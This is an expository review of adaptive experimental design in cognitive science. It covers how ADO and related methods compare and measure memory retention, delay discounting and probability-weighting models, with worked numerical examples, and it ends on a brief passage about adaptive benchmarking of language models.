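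The other objection is that a function with more parameters will naturally fit better. Lee (2004) compared retention functions with Bayesian methods and warned that an overly complicated model can fit one set of data well by capturing its noise, and will then predict new data poorly. Unless the comparison controls for complexity, the best-fitting retention model may fit best because it is more flexible. Navarro and colleagues also criticized judging models by fit alone, and used four retention models to demonstrate their alternative.

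This is a good reason to be cautious about the winning function, which has at least four adjustable parameters for 10 delays, but it doesn't justify the 105 functions that failed. A penalty for complexity can justify choosing a simple model over a complicated one, but it doesn't make the simple model fit. With few responses, a Bayesian comparison may favor a two-parameter curve even if the more complicated function is true, because there is not yet enough evidence to justify the additional parameters.

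The tasks also differ, which could matter. Wenzel and her co-authors tested cued recall and recognition after a number of intervening items, whereas the ADO participants freely recalled six words after up to 40 seconds of reading aloud. Since simple curves failed in five tasks, they would probably also fail in the ADO task given enough data. But we can't infer from those failures which of the three candidates is closest in the ADO task, or whether the same one is closest for everybody.

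### A wrong curve as a measuring tool

Memory researchers still use the power function. In *Items that are Subject to Retrieval-induced Forgetting show Slowed Forgetting over Time*, Meixensperger and Bäuml studied how practicing recall of some learned words can make related, unpracticed words harder to recall than unrelated control words. In two experiments, this effect was robust after 1 minute and 4 hours but had disappeared after 24 hours and 7 days. Meixensperger and Bäuml fitted power functions to the recall rates of both kinds of words to compare how quickly people forgot them.

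The comparison does not depend much on whether the power function is true. Suppose recall of the control words falls from 60 to 30 percent over a week, while recall of the related words falls from 45 to 30 percent. The related words lose 15 percentage points instead of 30, and a third of their initial recall instead of half. By either measure, people forget the related words more slowly, and any reasonable curve through these points would show the same difference.

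The choice of formula matters more if the gap between the two kinds of words stays the same. If recall of the control words fell from 60 to 40 percent and recall of the related words from 45 to 25, both would drop by 20 points, but that is 33 percent of the initial recall for the control words and 44 percent for the related words. A straight line would then show equal forgetting, while a power or exponential curve would show faster forgetting of the related words.

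## Experiments on delay discounting

In the 2009 retention experiments, the program carried its probabilities over from one person to the next, which made it hard to tell whether a formula was wrong or people simply differed. Delay discounting questions take only a few seconds each, so researchers can run a complete adaptive experiment on every participant. In 2016, Cavagnaro and colleagues used ADO in this way to compare six popular models of delay discounting. They found that no model was best overall and none adequately described the full range of behavior they saw.

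### Six formulas and no winner

Before testing people, Cavagnaro and colleagues ran simulations to compare their procedure with several non-adaptive ones.

The table shows five well-known discounting formulas from *all discount functions*, the reference list of the software package tempodisco. The dollar amounts are calculated for someone who values $100 in ten weeks at $50 today.

| Model | Share of value left after delay t | Value today of $100 in 1 week | Value today of $100 in 40 weeks |
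|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−kt) | $93 | $6 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | $91 | $20 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, w = 0.8 | w·e^(−kt) | $76 | $12 |
| Constant sensitivity, s = 0.5 | e^(−k·t^s) | $80 | $25 |
| Generalized hyperbolic, s = 0.5 | 1/(1 + kt)^s | $88 | $28 |

The quasi-hyperbolic model reduces any delayed reward by a fixed proportion and then discounts it exponentially. The constant sensitivity model uses a parameter, s, to stretch or compress time before discounting. If s is 2 instead of 0.5, the same person values $100 in one week at $99 and $100 in 20 weeks at only $6. The other four formulas cannot describe someone who barely discounts the first week and discounts later weeks more steeply, because under them value always falls fastest at the start.

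The quasi-hyperbolic model with w = 1 and the constant sensitivity model with s = 1 are both identical to the exponential model. If a participant discounts exponentially, three of the five models are therefore true at some setting of their parameters, although ADO treats the candidates as mutually exclusive. The Bayes factor will then usually favor the exponential model, because the larger models also spread their predictions over curves that the participant never produces. That result would mean that the extra parameters were unnecessary, but the larger models would still be true.

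The 2016 result has two possible explanations. Every participant may have followed one of the six formulas, but different participants followed different ones. In that case the list included the true model for each person, and only the idea of a universal law fails. Alternatively, some participants may have followed none of the six, and the program still had to divide probability among wrong models for them. Deciding between these explanations requires checking absolute fit for each participant, on questions the program did not choose, because comparing the models with one another can't settle the matter.

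Other research lends some support to the second reading. *Variable time preference* assumes that people discount exponentially but that their discount factor varies between choices. In two experiments, this model accounted for individuals' choice probabilities better than hyperbolic models did. It also produces the declining impatience that psychologists usually take as a sign of hyperbolic discounting. If this model is right, a set of candidates that includes exponential discounting only with a fixed discount factor would have the right formula for value but the wrong account of the variation, and the hyperbolic model could be selected because it imitates the effects of that variation.

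Ericson, White and colleagues (2015) argued in *Money Earlier or Later* that simple heuristics explain choices between earlier and later rewards better than discounting does. A person might weigh the extra money directly against the extra wait without working out what the later reward is worth today, in which case no discount curve would be right. However, the comparison between heuristics and discounting depends on which curves represent discounting. When Wulff and van den Bos (2018) reanalyzed the question in *Modeling Delay Discounting*, they added a two-parameter hyperbolic model because it often fits better than the standard one.

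Recent work on choosing among discounting models has mostly included the true model among the candidates, as the early ADO simulations did. Bailey and colleagues (2025, summarized by Behaviorist Book Club) simulated many data sets and compared three standard model-selection statistics. All three selected the true model most of the time.

### A discount rate in twenty questions

A clinic may want a measure of impatience even if nobody knows the right formula. Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, used ADO to estimate the discount rate k in the hyperbolic model. Their model also has a parameter β for how consistently a person chooses:

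P(wait) = 1/(1 + e^(β(V_now − V_later)))

The later reward was always a hypothetical $800, and its value today was 800/(1 + kt). The program chose the delay and the immediate amount for each question.

They compared this with a staircase method, which begins with a choice between $400 now and $800 after a delay. The next immediate offer drops to $200 if the participant takes the $400, and rises to $600 if the participant chooses to wait. Later adjustments shrink to $100, $50, $25 and $12.50. The staircase repeats this for seven delays from one week to ten years, for a total of 42 questions.

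Ahn and colleagues tested 58 students, 35 patients in treatment for substance use disorders, and 808 online workers. The students made two visits, about a month apart, and took each test twice per visit. The online workers took only the ADO test, with 20 questions per session. The researchers measured reliability with the concordance correlation, which is 1 only if each person's estimate is the same in both sessions, whereas an ordinary correlation can be 1 even if every estimate doubles.

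| Group | Highest reliability, ADO | Highest reliability, staircase | Questions to reach 0.9, ADO | Questions to reach 0.9, staircase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, visit 1 | 0.961 | 0.903 | 7 | not reached in 42 |
| Students, visit 2 | 0.982 | 0.946 | 6 | 39 |
| Patients | 0.973 | 0.892 | 11 | 27 |
| Online workers | 0.965 | not tested | 11 | not tested |

(The staircase figures are not quite consistent. The paper gives a maximum of 0.903 where it says that reliability never reached 0.9, and a maximum of 0.892 where it says that it did.)

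Reliability over a month is a fairer guide to how well the test measures a lasting trait. With ADO, it settled at around 0.8 within 10 questions, while with the staircase it was more erratic and mostly stayed below 0.8. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.8 for earlier tests, over intervals of up to a year. ADO's advantage is that it reaches the top of this range in a minute or two.

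ADO also looked three to five times as precise. At the students' first visit, the posterior standard deviation of log k was 0.122 with ADO and 0.413 with the staircase. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of about 1.13 in k for ADO and 1.51 for the staircase. But these figures come from the posterior, which is calculated on the assumption that the hyperbolic model is true.

The most informative questions are often the hardest to answer, and with consistent participants the program soon began repeating nearly the same question. Ahn and colleagues inserted easy questions to keep the task from becoming tiresome. They also excluded participants whose estimates were unusually uncertain, including 71 of the online workers, on the grounds that these people had chosen very inconsistently. But some of them may have consistently followed a rule that the hyperbolic model can't represent, since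 the model has to treat such choices as noise. Ahn and colleagues also report the results with these participants included.

Researchers have since begun using adaptive discounting tests in large studies. All of Us, an American health research program, documents an adaptive task in which participants make hypothetical choices between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one.

### Why a wrong curve can give the same number twice

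Reliability depends on whether a person answers similar questions in the same way, not on whether the formula that turns those answers into k is right. Even a formula with no psychological basis would give the same k each time if the questions and answers were the same.

ADO's questions do tend to be the same each time. Ahn and colleagues report that the program often moved quickly to a small region of possible questions, and that this region was often very consistent across sessions and visits. The hyperbolic model itself explains why. A small change in log k changes the value of the later reward in proportion to

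800·kt/(1 + kt)²

This is largest when kt = 1, the delay at which the reward has lost half its value. Once the program has a rough estimate of k, and setting aside the need to estimate β, the most informative question is therefore a choice between $400 now and $800 after a delay of about 1/k. Further questions mostly refine the estimate of one point on the curve.

Suppose Anna's discounting is quasi-hyperbolic, so that a reward t weeks away keeps a share of 0.7·e^(−0.01t) of its value, and Ben's is hyperbolic, with k = 0.05 per week. The program measures both with the hyperbolic model. Anna values $800 at $400 when it is about 34 weeks away, so the program estimates her k at about 0.030. Ben does so when it is 20 weeks away, so the program correctly estimates his k at 0.050. Repeating the measurements next month would give the same results, and Anna would again look more patient than Ben.

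| Reward | Anna's true value | Ben's true value | Value predicted from Anna's measured k |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 in 4 weeks | $538 | $667 | $715 |
| $800 in 34 weeks | $399 | $296 | $398 |
| $800 in 52 weeks | $333 | $222 | $314 |

Anna is the more patient of the two over a year, but much less patient over a month. If a clinician offers her $600 today or $800 in four weeks, the model predicts that she will wait, but she takes the $600. The test would not reveal this error, because almost any falling curve can pass through one well-measured point.

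The staircase tests seven delays, so it would give Anna a different k. A least-squares fit of the hyperbolic curve to her values at those delays gives a k of about 0.048, nearly the same as Ben's. Both methods could have a reliability of 1 and still give different estimates for her.

The students' results may show such a disagreement. If ADO and the staircase measured the same quantity with independent errors, their results should correlate at about √(0.961 × 0.903) = 0.93 at the first visit and 0.96 at the second. In four comparisons, the correlations ranged from 0.733 to 0.903. Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap to noise, mainly in the staircase, but such noise also lowers the staircase's agreement with itself, which the calculation already takes into account. The calculation assumes that each comparison used sessions from the same visit, and with 58 students the correlations are uncertain.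 Still, the lowest correlation is hard to explain by noise alone, and a wrong curve measured at different delays would produce this kind of gap.

Ahn and colleagues also defend ADO with a theorem that the posterior mean approaches the true value as data accumulate. The theorem assumes that k has a true value. If the hyperbolic model is wrong, the estimate instead approaches the k that fits best at the delays the program tests. They acknowledge that they can't say whether ADO's estimates are closest to people's "true internal states," and that the method needs a model that fits choices well.

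Ahn and colleagues' patient data included an example of a repeatable error. For the first 15 patients, the program did not allow k to exceed 0.1, and some estimates reached that limit. A patient whose true k was 0.5 would have received an estimate of about 0.1 in both sessions, so the two estimates would have agreed nearly perfectly while being five times too low. Ahn and colleagues noticed the problem and raised the limit to 1, which none of the remaining 20 patients reached. The reliability results were much the same with or without the affected patients. They could see this error because the estimates piled up at the limit, a sign that a wrong formula does not produce.

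Estimates of β might have revealed the model's misfit, since a model can account for some of its misfit by treating choices as less consistent. But β was much less repeatable than k, and Ahn and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. If nearly all the questions concern one delay, there is also little misfit to affect β.

The standard hyperbolic model has a well-known fault: it uses the same k for every amount. *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence* found that people discounted $10,000 less steeply than $100, even though the immediate offers were in the same proportion. A test that always offers $800 can't reveal this error, and its k may not apply to a patient's decisions about much smaller or larger sums. In the same study, the hyperbolic curve explained more of the variation than the exponential curve, although both explained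 much of it, so a model can fit well despite a known flaw.

A measured k can nevertheless be useful. Keidel and colleagues review studies in which people who discount more steeply have lower credit scores, borrow more on credit cards and are more likely to default on loans. The link with self-reported impulsivity is much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.10 in a sample of 1,252 people. Raising the reliability of the discounting measure from 0.7 to 0.95 would increase that correlation only to about 0.12. *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* (2017) reports even less predictive power for three families of tests given to online workers.

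These correlations test whether k is useful, but they are a weak test of the hyperbolic formula. A quasi-hyperbolic curve fitted to choices at the same delays could rank people in almost the same order, and would then predict their credit scores about as well. A more direct test is to estimate k from one set of delays and predict the same person's choices at other delays. In Anna's case, the formula would give the wrong prediction at four weeks.

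### A curve without a formula

In *Data-driven experimental design and model development using Gaussian process with active learning*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid choosing a formula before collecting data. Their co-authors included Myung and Pitt, who had helped develop ADO. Their method, GPAL, replaces the list of models with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The Gaussian process specifies how closely the value at one delay is related to the value at another, but not an equation for the curve.

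A common choice is to make the correlation between the values at two delays

exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where d is the difference between the logarithms of the delays and ℓ sets how smooth the curve should be. In an invented example, let ℓ be 1.5, and suppose that before any data the program expects a delayed reward to keep 0.6 of its value at every delay. Then it learns that this participant values a reward in four weeks at 0.4.

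| Delay | Correlation with 4 weeks | New estimate | Share of the initial variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.96 | 0.41 | 7 percent |
| 52 weeks | 0.23 | 0.55 | 95 percent |

The estimate at six weeks follows the new observation closely, while the estimate at a year hardly moves and remains very uncertain. In the simplest form of active learning, the program next tests the delay with the most uncertain estimate, which here would be far from four weeks. It then updates the whole curve and repeats. Under the hyperbolic model, the same observation would have supported a much stronger conclusion. A value of 0.4 at four weeks requires k = 0.375, which implies a value of 0.05 at a year.

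In a real discounting experiment, people choose between two rewards instead of stating a value, so the program also needs a rule that turns its curve into the probability of each choice. GPAL therefore removes the assumption about the shape of the curve but keeps an assumption about noise. It also assumes that the curve is somewhat smooth, so if the value of a reward drops sharply as soon as there is any delay, the fitted curve will tend to round off the drop.

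Chang and colleagues compared GPAL with ADO in two discounting experiments. GPAL was highly sensitive to individual differences and identified patterns that ADO missed. In *Data-driven modeling of delay discounting identifies novel discounting behavior*, Chang, Pitt and Myung attribute part of the problem to most models' assumption that a reward steadily loses value as the delay grows.

A student might violate this assumption by preferring $800 in September, when tuition is due, to $800 in July, when the money would soon be gone. None of the five formulas in the earlier table can produce a rising curve, and adding more of the same kind would not help. ADO would treat the preference for September as inconsistent choice. A flexible curve can show the rise if the program tests delays on both sides of it.

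Chang and colleagues proposed two new discounting models based on patterns in their data. The program's data collection did not depend on a particular formula, so the researchers could look at the resulting curves before writing equations to describe them. The new equations still need to be tested on new participants, because an equation designed to match a pattern will fit the data in which the pattern was found.

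The flexible curve is harder to use as a measurement. The hyperbolic model gives each patient a single number, k, and a larger k means greater impatience at every delay. Two flexible curves may cross, in which case neither person is more impatient at every delay, and a clinician has to decide which delays matter. The delay at which a reward loses half its value could summarize each curve, but it would hide the difference between Anna and Ben. Chang and colleagues see GPAL as a middle ground between raw data, which are hard to interpret, and parametric models, which rely on strong assumptions.

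A more flexible model should also require more trials. In the invented example, the hyperbolic model predicts choices at a year from one observation at four weeks, but the flexible curve has to be tested at a year too. Those extra questions are the only way to find out whether the hyperbolic model is wrong, though if it is right, they mostly confirm what it already predicted.

### One participant, three programs

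Anna would get different questions in an adaptive experiment that compares only the exponential and hyperbolic models, one that measures k, and one that fits a flexible curve.

| Task | Where the questions tend to go | Result for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model | Around 145 weeks, where the two curves differ most | Hyperbolic |
| Measure k | Around 34 weeks, where the reward has lost half its value | k of about 0.030 |
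| Learn the curve | Delays far from those already tested | A steep early drop, then a slow decline |

The figure of 145 weeks applies when both models have already been fitted at the 34-week point. At a delay of 145 weeks, the exponential model predicts that Anna will value $800 at about $40, and the hyperbolic model predicts $151. She values it at $131, so her answers favor the hyperbolic model. At 300 weeks she values it at $28, which is closer to the exponential model's prediction of $2 than to the hyperbolic model's $81. The program is unlikely to test that delay, because the two predictions differ less at 300 weeks than at 145.

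Adding the quasi-hyperbolic model to the list would work for Anna, since it describes her exactly, but the researcher would need a reason to suspect it. Her answers to questions about the next few weeks would provide one. Both original models value $800 in four weeks at more than $700 today, but Anna would take $600 today instead. The two models' values differ by only about $20 at that delay, so a program that compares the models would rarely test it, and one that measures k has no need to. GPAL is more likely to test it because it does not assume that answers about a 34-week delay determine the value at four weeks.

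A researcher could therefore use a flexible curve with a small group first, add any new shapes to the list of candidates, and then use ADO to compare them. Later patients would not all have to answer the extra questions. But the small group may not include anyone like Anna, so even a 20-question clinical test should include a few fixed questions at short and long delays. If a patient's answers to those questions contradict the measured k, that patient needs a different curve, even if k closely matches last month's value.

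## Experiments on risky choice

Researchers have tested models of risky choice both on gambles selected to separate known formulas and on thousands of randomly generated gambles. In 2013, Daniel Cavagnaro, Mark Pitt, Richard Gonzalez and Jay Myung used ADO to compare five versions of the curve that adjusts probabilities in cumulative prospect theory. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on almost 10,000 problems and found predictable patterns that none of the five versions can produce.

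### Five curves for adjusting a probability

In a typical probability weighting function, w(p), a 10 percent chance counts as about 16 percent and a 90 percent chance as about 79 percent, which may help explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. The 2013 study compared these forms:

| Form | w(p) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p | none |
| Tversky-Kahneman | p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ) | γ |
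| Prelec, one parameter | e^(−(−ln p)^α) | α |
| Prelec, two parameters | e^(−β(−ln p)^α) | α, β |
| Linear in log odds | δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ] | γ, δ |

The last two forms have one parameter for how curved the function is and another for how high it lies. In the one-parameter forms, a single parameter sets both. For example, the one-parameter Prelec curve always crosses the line w(p) = p at about p = 0.37.

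*Cumulative* prospect theory applies the curve to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. As *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* sets out, the weight of an outcome is w(chance of at least this much) minus w(chance of more than this). In the 2013 design, every gamble offered the same three prizes, all of them gains. If the worst prize has a value of 0, the best a value of 1 and the middle one a value of v, a gamble is worth

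V = (1 − v)·w(p_best) + v·w(p_best + p_middle)

The value curve, the weighting function and the choice rule only make predictions in combination, so Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, fitted 256 versions of the theory. The three parts interacted significantly, which means the best weighting function can depend on the other two. This design avoids the common difficulty of choosing a value curve because, with fixed prizes, the whole curve reduces to the single number v. The experimenter still has to assume a choice rule.

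### A pair of gambles that separates two curves

Suppose one person's curve is linear in log odds, with γ = 0.67 and δ = 0.86, and another's is a two-parameter Prelec curve, with α = 0.66 and β = 1.04. The two curves never differ by more than about 0.02.

| Probability | Linear in log odds | Prelec |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 0.2 | 0.254 | 0.241 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.442 |
| 0.7 | 0.603 | 0.591 |
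| 0.8 | 0.685 | 0.679 |
| 0.9 | 0.789 | 0.790 |

Let v be 0.5 for both people. If they can have the middle prize for certain or toss a coin for the best or the worst, both curves predict that they take the middle prize. Most pairs of gambles are like this one. But consider the following pair:

- Gamble A: 10 percent chance of the best prize, 70 percent of the middle, 20 percent of the worst
- Gamble B: 20 percent chance of the best prize, 50 percent of the middle, 30 percent of the worst

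Under the log-odds curve, A is worth 0.425 and B is worth 0.428, so it predicts B. Under the Prelec curve, they are worth 0.422 and 0.416, so it predicts A. Cavagnaro and colleagues compared two similar curves of their own and found that, with probabilities rounded to the nearest 0.05, only 201 of 5,940 pairs separated them. A participant who answered 100 questions chosen at random from that set would see only three or four that separate the curves, so ADO should suit this problem well.

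The two curves predict different choices for this pair only if v is between about 0.46 and 0.52. The experimenter sets the prizes without knowing how much a participant values the middle one, so the program has to estimate v while it compares the curves.

The assumed noise matters even more. In one simulation, Cavagnaro and colleagues gave every choice a 25 percent chance of going against the participant's true preference, however close the two gambles were in value. The log-odds curve then predicts that people choose gamble A 25 percent of the time, the Prelec curve predicts 75 percent, and about six choices would typically be enough for odds of 20 to 1. But if people choose more randomly when two gambles are nearly equal, and pick the better one 75 percent of the time when the values differ by 0.1, the predictions become 49 and 52 percent, and reaching the same odds would take over 2,000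 choices. If people do behave this way, a program that assumes a constant error rate will treat nearly random choices as strong evidence. Cavagnaro and colleagues noted that tying errors to the gambles' values would require further assumptions and more computation.

### Different people, different curves

In an earlier simulation by Cavagnaro and colleagues, ADO identified the correct theory among four theories of risky choice. The simulations of weighting functions also identified the correct form, but one of them showed that questions optimized to distinguish two forms may not distinguish the others well. ADO first chose 30 pairs to distinguish expected utility from the Tversky-Kahneman curve, which had generated the choices. When Cavagnaro and colleagues analyzed the same choices with all five forms as candidates, the probability of the true form rose only from 0.20 to 0.29.

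In the experiment with people, no single form was best for everyone, but the two-parameter Prelec and log-odds curves were best most often. For two participants, expected utility had the highest posterior probability even though another form fitted better, because the Bayes factor favored the simpler model. The priors were uniform over each parameter's range. Narrower priors around realistic curves would have penalized the more flexible forms less.

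To check for participants whom none of the forms described, Cavagnaro and colleagues added a "null" model that chooses at random. The null model affected the result for only one participant, for whom its probability reached 0.47. They suggested that this person may have misunderstood the instructions, paid no attention or answered randomly. But the test is lenient, because a form only has to predict choices better than chance. A curve that correctly predicted 70 of 100 choices, with an assumed error rate of 25 percent, would be favored over random choice by about 2,000 to 1, even if the other 30 choices followed a pattern that a different theory would explain.

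The two winning formulas agree on nearly all ordinary choices, so even if both are wrong, the difference between them hardly matters for predicting those choices. It matters a great deal for rare events. In the example, one curve gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of 0.00008 and the other gives it 0.0028, a difference of more than 30-fold. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, which used probabilities that small, found no empirical tests of such curves below 0.01. The probabilities in the 2013 gambles varied in steps of 0.1, so winning a comparison on those gambles is a poor reason to trust a formula at one in a million, especially if the formula is only an approximation.

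Both winning models let curvature and height vary separately, which suggests that people differ in how finely they distinguish probabilities and in how attractive they find gambling in general. This is probably the more durable result, because it could be true even if neither equation is correct.

### Curves that change with the questions

Other studies also found large individual differences. In *Parametric Preference Functionals Under Risk in the Gain Domain*, a form of prospect theory or rank-dependent utility (a theory that weights outcomes by rank in the same way) captured most behavior. But many people had S-shaped curves, which bend the opposite way from the usual curve.

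Some of this variation may come from the questions. Wilcox (2015), in *Unusual estimates of probability weighting functions*, usually found populations dominated by "optimists," who overweight the best outcome at every probability. In another experiment, he found that including pairs of similar-looking gambles, which invite people to simplify, flattened the estimated curves. Gambles A and B above might well have that effect.

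*On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) proposes that people perceive a probability more precisely when they expect to encounter it often. A change in expectations should therefore change the probability weighting curve. The paper reports two experiments that support this. In two macaques, mixed sequences of gambles produced the usual curve and repeated gambles produced the opposite shape. An ADO program gives each participant a selected and often repetitive series of gambles, so it could alter the curve it is meant to measure. Its estimates would then include this change as if it were a characteristic of the participant.

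A curved weighting function can also appear when people don't distort probabilities. Zilker and Pachur, in *Nonlinear Probability Weighting Can Reflect Attentional Biases in Sequential Sampling*, simulated people who gather evidence about two options over time and pay more attention to one of them. They then fitted cumulative prospect theory to the simulated choices, and the biases in attention showed up as changes in the weighting function. In the earlier simulations, where expected utility theory was fitted to choices generated by prospect theory, the wrong model predicted badly. Here the wrong model gives a plausible estimate of probability distortion when the actual cause is attention.

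This could matter in clinical work. A 2017 paper by Gabriel Aranovich, Cavagnaro, Pitt and others uses formal models to analyze risky decisions in obsessive-compulsive and hoarding disorders. The grant database Grantome lists it among the publications of a project to develop ADO. If patients in such a study looked longer at the safe option than other people do, the fitted weighting functions could differ between the groups even if both treated probabilities alike.

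### Choices on almost 10,000 problems

Peterson and colleagues instead used a data set of 9,831 risky-choice problems, when the largest earlier one had fewer than 300. They trained neural networks on about 9,000 of the problems and tested them on the remaining 1,000 or so, averaging the results over 50 runs. Each network had to respect the assumptions of a particular class of theories. In "neural prospect theory," for example, the network could learn any value curve and any weighting function, but it had to combine them as prospect theory does. If even the best member of a class predicts poorly, the problem is in the assumptions its members share, and a better equation for the value curve or weighting function won't fix it.

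The table gives the share of problems in which each model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

| Model | What it can learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | Any value curve | 81.41 percent |
| Neural prospect theory | Any value curve and weighting function | 82.33 percent |
| Mixture of theories | When to use each of two value curves and two weighting functions | 84.15 percent |
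| Unconstrained network | Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81 percent |

The unconstrained network predicted the majority choice correctly about 2.5 percentage points more often than the best version of prospect theory, or in one more problem out of 40. Prospect theory's advantage over expected utility was less than one point. By this measure, the classical theories miss more than twice as much structure as the weighting function added, although they already predict most majority choices. Peterson and colleagues mainly used squared error in the predicted choice rates, which also penalizes a model that predicts the right majority but gets its size wrong.

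The learned weighting function beat every form that theorists had proposed and still fell short, so the gap did not come from a poor choice of function. The largest improvement came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble separately. The value of a prize apparently depends on what the other gamble offers, which all five candidates in the 2013 experiment rule out. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 other well-known theories, including several in which context matters, and none did better than prospect theory. BEAST, the most successful earlier model of context, also fell behind the network as the amount of data grew.

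An unconstrained network predicts choices well but provides little explanation of them, so Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems on which its predictions differed most from those of the classical theories. In many of these problems, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Others offered a choice between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble. They then built the mixture-of-theories model. When one gamble is plainly inferior, the model uses a fixed probability for choosing it. In all other problems, it mixes two value curves and two weighting functions according to the properties of both gambles. One value curve treats gains and losses alike, while the other gives losses more weight. One weighting function is a straight line, and the other overweights small probabilities.

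The classical theories are therefore parts of a larger model, and each is useful for some problems. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the model to individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory. They also replicated their main findings with 1,000 new problems and new participants.

Cumulative prospect theory beat original prospect theory on samples the size of earlier experiments, but did worse than it on the full data set. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets may have kept psychological theories simple. According to a commentary in *Science*, quoted by the NOMIS Foundation, there are dozens of competing theories of choice and little consensus on which is best.

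### Newer theories from the same data

Researchers have continued to search this data set, known as choices13k, for better theories. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a program that searches for equations instead of training a neural network. The program rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory was 82.4 percent accurate, only 0.07 percentage points above neural prospect theory and below the mixture of theories. The program's best equation values gambles much as prospect theory does but then counts only the advantages of each gamble over the other. This result supports the earlier conclusion that people compare gambles rather than value each one separately, though both come from the same data.

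*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a language model to predict the choices and give reasons for them. The reasons that appeared in at least ten problems include both "Risk-Seeking" and "Risk-seeking Behavior," as well as "Delay Discounting," although the gambles involve no delays. A model can learn to predict a large data set accurately without showing much about which explanation is right. Researchers have also used the same approach to build theories of other kinds of choice. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained networks on more than 2,400 two-player games and again found that reasoning depends on context.

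The conclusions that choices13k can support depend on how the researchers collected it. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes an early version with 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, which the researchers drew at random from a larger artificial set. The sample is broad only relative to the problems that the generating program could produce, so an accuracy of 84.81 percent might not carry over to buying insurance or choosing a medical treatment. Participants also received feedback on the results in some blocks of trials, so they could learn from experience, whereas prospect theory was designed for gambles that people only read about.

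Participants also could not lose real money. According to *SimBench* (2025), they received 10 percent of their reward as a bonus, and a negative reward gave a bonus of $0. Someone who wants to maximize the bonus should treat a loss of $1 and a loss of $50 alike. A model that uses these data to learn when people care about losses may partly be learning how people respond to this payment rule.

*SimBench* also gives an average of only 17 responses per question. If 60 percent of the population prefers gamble A, a majority of 17 independent respondents will still choose B about 20 percent of the time, so even a perfect model would be marked wrong on about one in five such problems. This sampling noise limits how high any accuracy score can go. It must also account for part of the 15 percent that the unconstrained network gets wrong, so that figure does not measure how much human behavior is still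 to be explained.

Averaging over people could also create some of the apparent context effects. For example, if a third of people rank three gambles A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. No single value for each gamble can reproduce these majorities, so a model of the average choices would need to include context effects even though no individual shows them. The individual-level results of Peterson and colleagues make it unlikely that averaging explains all of the apparent context effects, but their individual models started from one trained on the combined data.

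### The questions that ADO left out

Cavagnaro and colleagues did not use pairs in which one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings and a better chance of reaching some. Cumulative prospect theory predicts a preference for the dominant gamble whatever the weighting function, so such pairs can't help to separate the five forms.

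But people do choose dominated gambles. Consider this pair:

- Gamble F: 85 percent chance of $96, 5 percent of $90, 10 percent of $12
- Gamble G: 90 percent chance of $96, 5 percent of $14, 5 percent of $12

G dominates F because it gives a better chance of $96, the same chance of at least $90 and a better chance of more than $12. All five candidate models predict a preference for G, but more than half of the undergraduates tested on this pair in 1998 chose F.

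In the original prospect theory, two events that each have probability p/2 can together receive more weight than one event with probability p, so splitting a prize into two slightly smaller ones can make a gamble look better. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* explains that theorists introduced rank-dependent weighting to remove such violations of dominance. Peterson and colleagues point out that their network version of the original theory, unlike the cumulative version, can still produce these violations. With enough data, the original version predicted slightly better than the cumulative one.

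Allowing dominated pairs into the 2013 experiment might not have exposed the problem. The experiment used three fixed prizes, which usually make dominance easy to see, and F and G need four different prizes. The large sample included more varied gambles, and researchers didn't have to know in advance which ones prospect theory would fail to explain.

Researchers who already suspect that an assumption shared by the models is wrong can test it without asking thousands of questions, but they have to think of the right test. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, for example, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) used a new measure of preferences and found that expected utility works well except near certainty, where it fails for about 40 percent of participants. They also strongly rejected prospect theory's probability weighting. In another experiment, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues found regularities that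 no prominent model could explain, and proposed a new model based on a gamble's "upside potential."

Broad samples, by contrast, provide little evidence about which curve fits an individual. The figures in *SimBench* imply that each person answered only about 17 questions. If similar weighting functions disagree on 3 or 4 percent of pairs, most participants would see at most one question that separates those functions. The large data set could therefore show that the classical candidates share an error, but not whether a particular person has a Prelec or a log-odds curve. ADO can devote a whole session to gambles that separate the two curves. The result is useful if one of the curves describes that person well enough, but those gambles are poorly suited to testing whether it does.

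## Adaptive tests of what language models can do and prefer

Researchers also give adaptive tests to language models. Running a full benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can take hours, so researchers fit a statistical model to the answers of earlier systems and use it to pick a few informative questions for each new one. Others measure what language models prefer by fitting utilities to their choices between pairs of outcomes, and use the fit to choose which pairs to ask about next. Both approaches resemble using ADO to measure a person, because they assume one model of the responses and estimate its parameters.

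### Matching questions to ability

The benchmark research borrows item response theory from educational testing, as Sloman and colleagues did for their simulated ability test. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, set the probability of a correct answer at

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

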